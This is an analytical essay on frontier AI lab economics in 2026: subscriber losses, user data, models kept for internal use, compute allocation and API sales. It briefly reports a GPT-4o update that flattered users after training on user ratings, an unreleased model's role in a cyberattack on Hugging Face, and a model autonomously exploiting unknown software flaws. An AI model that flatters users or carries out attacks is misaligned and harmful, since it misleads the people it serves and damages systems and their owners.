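A lab could recover its losses on heavy subscribers if some of them bring in their employers as customers. Anthropic loses about $1,300 over three months on the heavy subscriber who costs it $432 a month more than the fee. Suppose this person's employer then starts paying for their use by the token. A heavy coder on the Enterprise plan spends up to about $1,500 a month. If serving costs take 15% of that, Anthropic keeps about $1,275 and recovers its loss in roughly a month. If only one such subscriber in twenty brings in an employer, recovering the loss on all twenty takes about 20 months, or less if colleagues join too. The conversion rates are invented, but on these numbers a lab could expect AGI in three years and still find heavy subscribers worth having.

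Labs also need revenue to pay for chips. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it must pay even if its customers use little, and it told investors that to do so it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Revenue from customers helps a company with that plan even if they leave in two years. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it isn't short of money this year, but that is less than a third of what it has promised to spend.

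Investors strengthen this incentive. Press reports before the share sale discussed a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion, or about 46 to 61 times Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. If investors applied the same multiple to new sales, an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue would add around $50 billion to the company's value. The company could then sell shares to buy chips long before revenue from customers had covered the cost of the chips. Investors don't price companies so mechanically, but fast growth helps a lab raise money.

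The reply fits OpenAI's consumer business less well. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid. Earning money from the rest through subscriptions or advertising could take years, so serving them makes more sense for a company that expects to sell ordinary products for a long time. But light users are cheap to serve, so OpenAI may not be giving up much research to keep them.

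### User data

Another reply is that labs get data from customers as well as money. In a data flywheel, more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. A lab that wanted AGI soon might therefore accept low prices in exchange for faster progress.

User data can explain only part of the labs' low prices, because their terms restrict which data they can use. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it, and keep that data for up to five years. The change did not cover business plans or the API. OpenAI's policies in 2025 allowed it to train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but excluded business and API data by default. Google could use consumer Gemini chats, depending on the user's settings, and prompts sent through the unpaid version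 of its API, but not prompts sent through the paid version.

Under terms like these, cutting API prices brings a lab almost no new training data. The flywheel better explains free tiers and cheap personal plans, especially those that include coding agents.

A coding session can give a lab several kinds of training signal. The user keeps, edits or discards each change the agent proposes, and the software's tests pass or fail. The lab can reward the model for changes the user kept, or train it on the user's corrected version. Even if the lab doesn't train on the session directly, its engineers can look at where agents fail and build similar practice tasks.

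Published evidence that training on user data improves frontier models is thin. The clearest result comes from Cursor, which reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But users accept or reject autocomplete suggestions within seconds, while a flaw in an agent's work may not appear for weeks, and users can accept bad code. Cursor also trains its larger Composer models on proprietary data, starting from open-weight models, but that doesn't show how much the data contributes to their quality.

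User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery.

Labs can also get training signal without customers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check. That training used no user ratings, and it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Labs can build similar environments for programming, where tests check the answers, and have existing models write new problems. They can also record their own engineers' work with coding agents, without the restrictions that apply to customers' data. As models become able to create and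 check more of their own training tasks, labs have less reason to sell cheaply to get data. A lab that expects AGI soon presumably expects models to gain this ability soon too.

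## Models and computing power kept for internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic sold strong models to almost anyone in 2026, but their own staff sometimes had better ones. The sceptics' argument depends on labs holding little back, so it matters which models they kept off general sale and why.

| Model | Time off general sale | Who had it meanwhile | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15 weeks until a comparable model went on sale | Anthropic's staff from February 24; over 50 other organisations from April 7 | Risk of cyberattacks |
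| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days, from June 12 to July 1 | No customers | US export controls |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | No release planned as of August | Anthropic's staff | An exploratory model, never meant for sale |
| GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks from August 7 | Some of OpenAI's staff | Risk of cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Still internal in September | OpenAI | None given |

### Why labs held models back

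Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of this ability, and that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Selected organisations could use the model through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in free usage. It first released a model of this class to the general public, Fable 5, on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

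The analyst Ben Thompson saw other motives, arguing in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Anthropic was already short of chips for the models it sold, and that flat-rate subscribers would have made the shortage much worse. Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's chips in May and put Fable 5 on sale in June, which fits his argument.

Safety is a better explanation than a chip shortage for why Anthropic still restricts Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, according to Anthropic (2026), and Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. The same is true of Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also have the same price. Selling Mythos to everyone would take no more chip time per token than selling Fable, so a chip shortage can't explain the restriction. Anthropic also earns no premium by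 restricting Mythos.

Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch because of a US government order. The order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending access for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5, though an observer who saw only that it had been withdrawn might have thought the company was saving it for research.

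OpenAI delayed Astra under its own safety policy. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it later concluded that Astra did. The September 3 launch began with a limited set of organisations, and paid ChatGPT plans and the API were due to follow within days (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

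The safety explanation is convincing here because OpenAI restricted Astra internally too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the week after August 7, the company cut the GPUs it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. A lab that delayed a model to get ahead in research would hardly have done that. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

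Model 2 is closer to what the sceptics would expect from a lab near AGI. Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it was only about a month of progress ahead on a general index of capabilities. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, and may also have thought it too dangerous to release or too useful to rivals.

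Anthropic also tried to sell a model while keeping one use of it for itself. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards secretly made it less effective at helping customers develop frontier language models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could accelerate their own development, and it expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after an outcry from researchers, as Willison recorded. One critic, Jeremy Howard, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. He argued that a lab that wanted to slow self-improving AI should bar itself from such research and give everyone else access. The episode shows that a lab can reserve a model's most strategically valuable use and give up almost no revenue, so a lab near AGI may restrict that use rather than stop selling altogether.

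Other cases are harder to interpret. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but did not explain why OpenAI hadn't released the model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index in October 2026. Labs might hold back such models because the models are unfinished or expensive to run.

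### How labs divide their chips

Labs also keep computing power for internal use, and they seem to keep more than they sell. Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, said in August 2026 that labs had been using about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for inference. The development share is small because most of the work goes into earlier experiments. He estimated that the main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while Anthropic had multiple gigawatts.

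The 40% figure is roughly consistent with Anthropic's revenue, which ran at about $33 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Patel says the company began the year with just under 2 gigawatts and would end it with more than 5. If it averaged 2.5 gigawatts in the first half and sold 40% of that, each megawatt sold brought in about $33 million a year, within Patel's range of $30–40 million. A 35% share would also fit, at about $38 million.

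Patel also thinks the share going to inference had been falling for about three months. He reasons that Anthropic kept adding more compute each month while its revenue stopped growing as fast, so more of the new chips must have gone to research. This inference is weaker than he makes it sound, because revenue depends on three things:

Revenue = total compute × share sold × revenue per megawatt sold

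Suppose a lab has 3 gigawatts of computing power, sells 40% of it and earns $40 million per megawatt sold, for revenue of $48 billion. It then grows to 4 gigawatts, and revenue rises to $56 billion. If it still earns $40 million per megawatt sold, the share it sells has fallen to 35%. If it earns $35 million, the share is still 40%. Patel can't tell which happened without knowing how much the lab earned per megawatt sold.

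Price cuts or weaker demand that left chips idle could reduce that figure. Price cuts probably don't explain much of Anthropic's slowdown before August, since its main API cuts came in September. But Anthropic lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales in June, and Patel himself says labs earn less per megawatt when they hold back their best models. The share may well have fallen, but revenue alone isn't enough to show that it did.

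According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices by mid-August, which comes to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. The research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

The tokens OpenAI's researchers use are probably still a small part of what it could sell. If 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 each per working day (both numbers are guesses), their tokens would cost $500 million a year at API prices, or about 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Experiments probably use far more compute than the agents that help run them.

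An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a researcher's. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Aschenbrenner predicted pressure to move chips from serving customers to research, which would begin around the automated researcher stage.

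When OpenAI restricted Astra, its researchers used fewer GPUs for Astra-class models but 17.2% more for other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Those percentages imply that total GPU use fell by only about 2%. The data cover one week and one kind of training, but they suggest that the researchers had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

### How selling pays for research

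If research could use every chip, selling inference might seem wasteful, but customers pay for the research chips too. The share of its compute that a lab must sell to pay for all of it is:

Share sold = yearly cost of a megawatt ÷ yearly revenue from a megawatt sold

If a megawatt costs $12.5 million and earns $50 million when sold, the lab needs to sell 25% of its capacity to cover its computing costs and can use the other 75% for research. If a megawatt earns only $25 million, the lab has to sell 50%. At $35 million, the middle of Patel's range, it has to sell about 36%, a little less than the 40% he says labs sell. These figures leave out staff and other costs.

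By the same formula, a price cut can leave less compute for research. If revenue per megawatt falls by a fifth, from $35 million to $28 million, the lab must sell 45% of its compute to cover the cost. The lab can prevent this by producing more tokens from each megawatt. If revenue per megawatt doubles to $70 million, it needs to sell only 18%. Patel expects labs to respond to higher revenue by giving more of their compute to research.

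Selling can also increase the total. A lab that sells a megawatt for a year gives up a megawatt-year of research. At the first set of prices, the $50 million it earns pays for four megawatt-years later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the delay matters. Let *r* be the revenue from a megawatt-year, *c* the price of another one, and *d* the value of a megawatt-year of research when the new chips arrive, as a fraction of its value now. Selling helps research as long as:

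(*r* ÷ *c*) × *d* > 1

With *r* at $50 million and *c* at $12.5 million, *d* only has to be more than 0.25, so the lab should keep the chips for research only if a year of research now is worth more than four times as much as the same amount later. An intelligence explosion might make research now that valuable, because the first lab to automate its research could have won by the time the new chips arrived.

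The trade gets worse as chips become scarce. Patel says SpaceX has sold computing power to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt. SpaceX could charge that much because its data centres already existed, while customers usually sign contracts for computing power long before the data centres are built. If a megawatt costs $40 million, *d* must be more than 0.8, and a lab that earns only $35 million per megawatt can't gain by selling one megawatt to buy another.

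Patel thinks labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Once no more compute is available in time to matter, labs can't use extra revenue to buy more chips for research. That limit would affect the labs as a group before any single lab, because a lab with enough money could still outbid another for existing chips.

### The case for ending API sales

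In Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz gives a reason unrelated to research for selling products instead of models. He thinks five to seven labs may end up at the frontier, including some that don't need AI to make a profit. That would reduce what any of them can charge for tokens, and the profits would go to whoever has the most compute or builds the best products.

In some businesses, an advantage is worth much less once others share it. Suppose a model finds a 1% price gap between two exchanges, on $100 million of trades a year. A single trader can make $1 million a year from it. If a second trader accepts half the margin, the gap shrinks to 0.5%, and the two share only $500,000. A lab whose model was good at finding such gaps might earn more by trading than by selling the model to every trading firm.

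A lab that kept a model to trade with would have to be good at trading, and most of its customers know their own businesses better than it does. The trading firm Jane Street has traders, capital and years of experience, and Patel says it gets far more value from AI tokens than the labs make in profit by selling them. (Jane Street sponsors the podcast.) He also says Jane Street had an exclusive contract for GPT-5.6's Ultrafast mode. A contract like that lets a lab charge for scarce access without becoming a trading firm. A lab could perhaps build a few businesses of its own, in trading or drug discovery, but it would struggle to replace every company that uses its API.

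Distillation is a stronger reason to withhold models. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Thompson adds that a lab that stops distillation also pays less for chips, because companies hosting weaker open models can't afford to bid as much for them.

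Raising prices would do little to stop distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, they would cost $800,000 in total at Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens. Even at ten times that price, $8 million would be a small expense for a rival trying to catch up with a frontier lab. Withholding the model works much better, but the lab also loses every honest customer. Anthropic has instead kept selling its models while trying to detect and block distillation.

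Ending API sales would be especially costly for a company about to list its shares. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage. It could keep selling some of them its own products, such as Claude Code, but losing the rest would leave it much less money for the computing power it has promised to buy.

Altman objects on political grounds, and told an interviewer in July that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". OpenAI also makes money by selling access, so his principles and his company's interests both favor selling. They would conflict only if OpenAI could earn more by keeping its best model for internal use.

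Labs might find it hard to withhold their models even if they would all prefer to. Suppose three equal labs have similar new models, and customers would pay $30 billion a year for access to one of them. If one lab sells while the others withhold, it could use the $30 billion to rent 2.4 gigawatts of computing power at $12.5 million per megawatt. Serving the customers would take 0.6 gigawatts at $50 million of revenue per megawatt, leaving 1.8 gigawatts for research, about as much as Anthropic's entire capacity at the start of 2026. The other two labs would then have to sell as well or fall behind in research. A lab with a long lead could still withhold its model, and so could all three labs if a government barred them all from selling.
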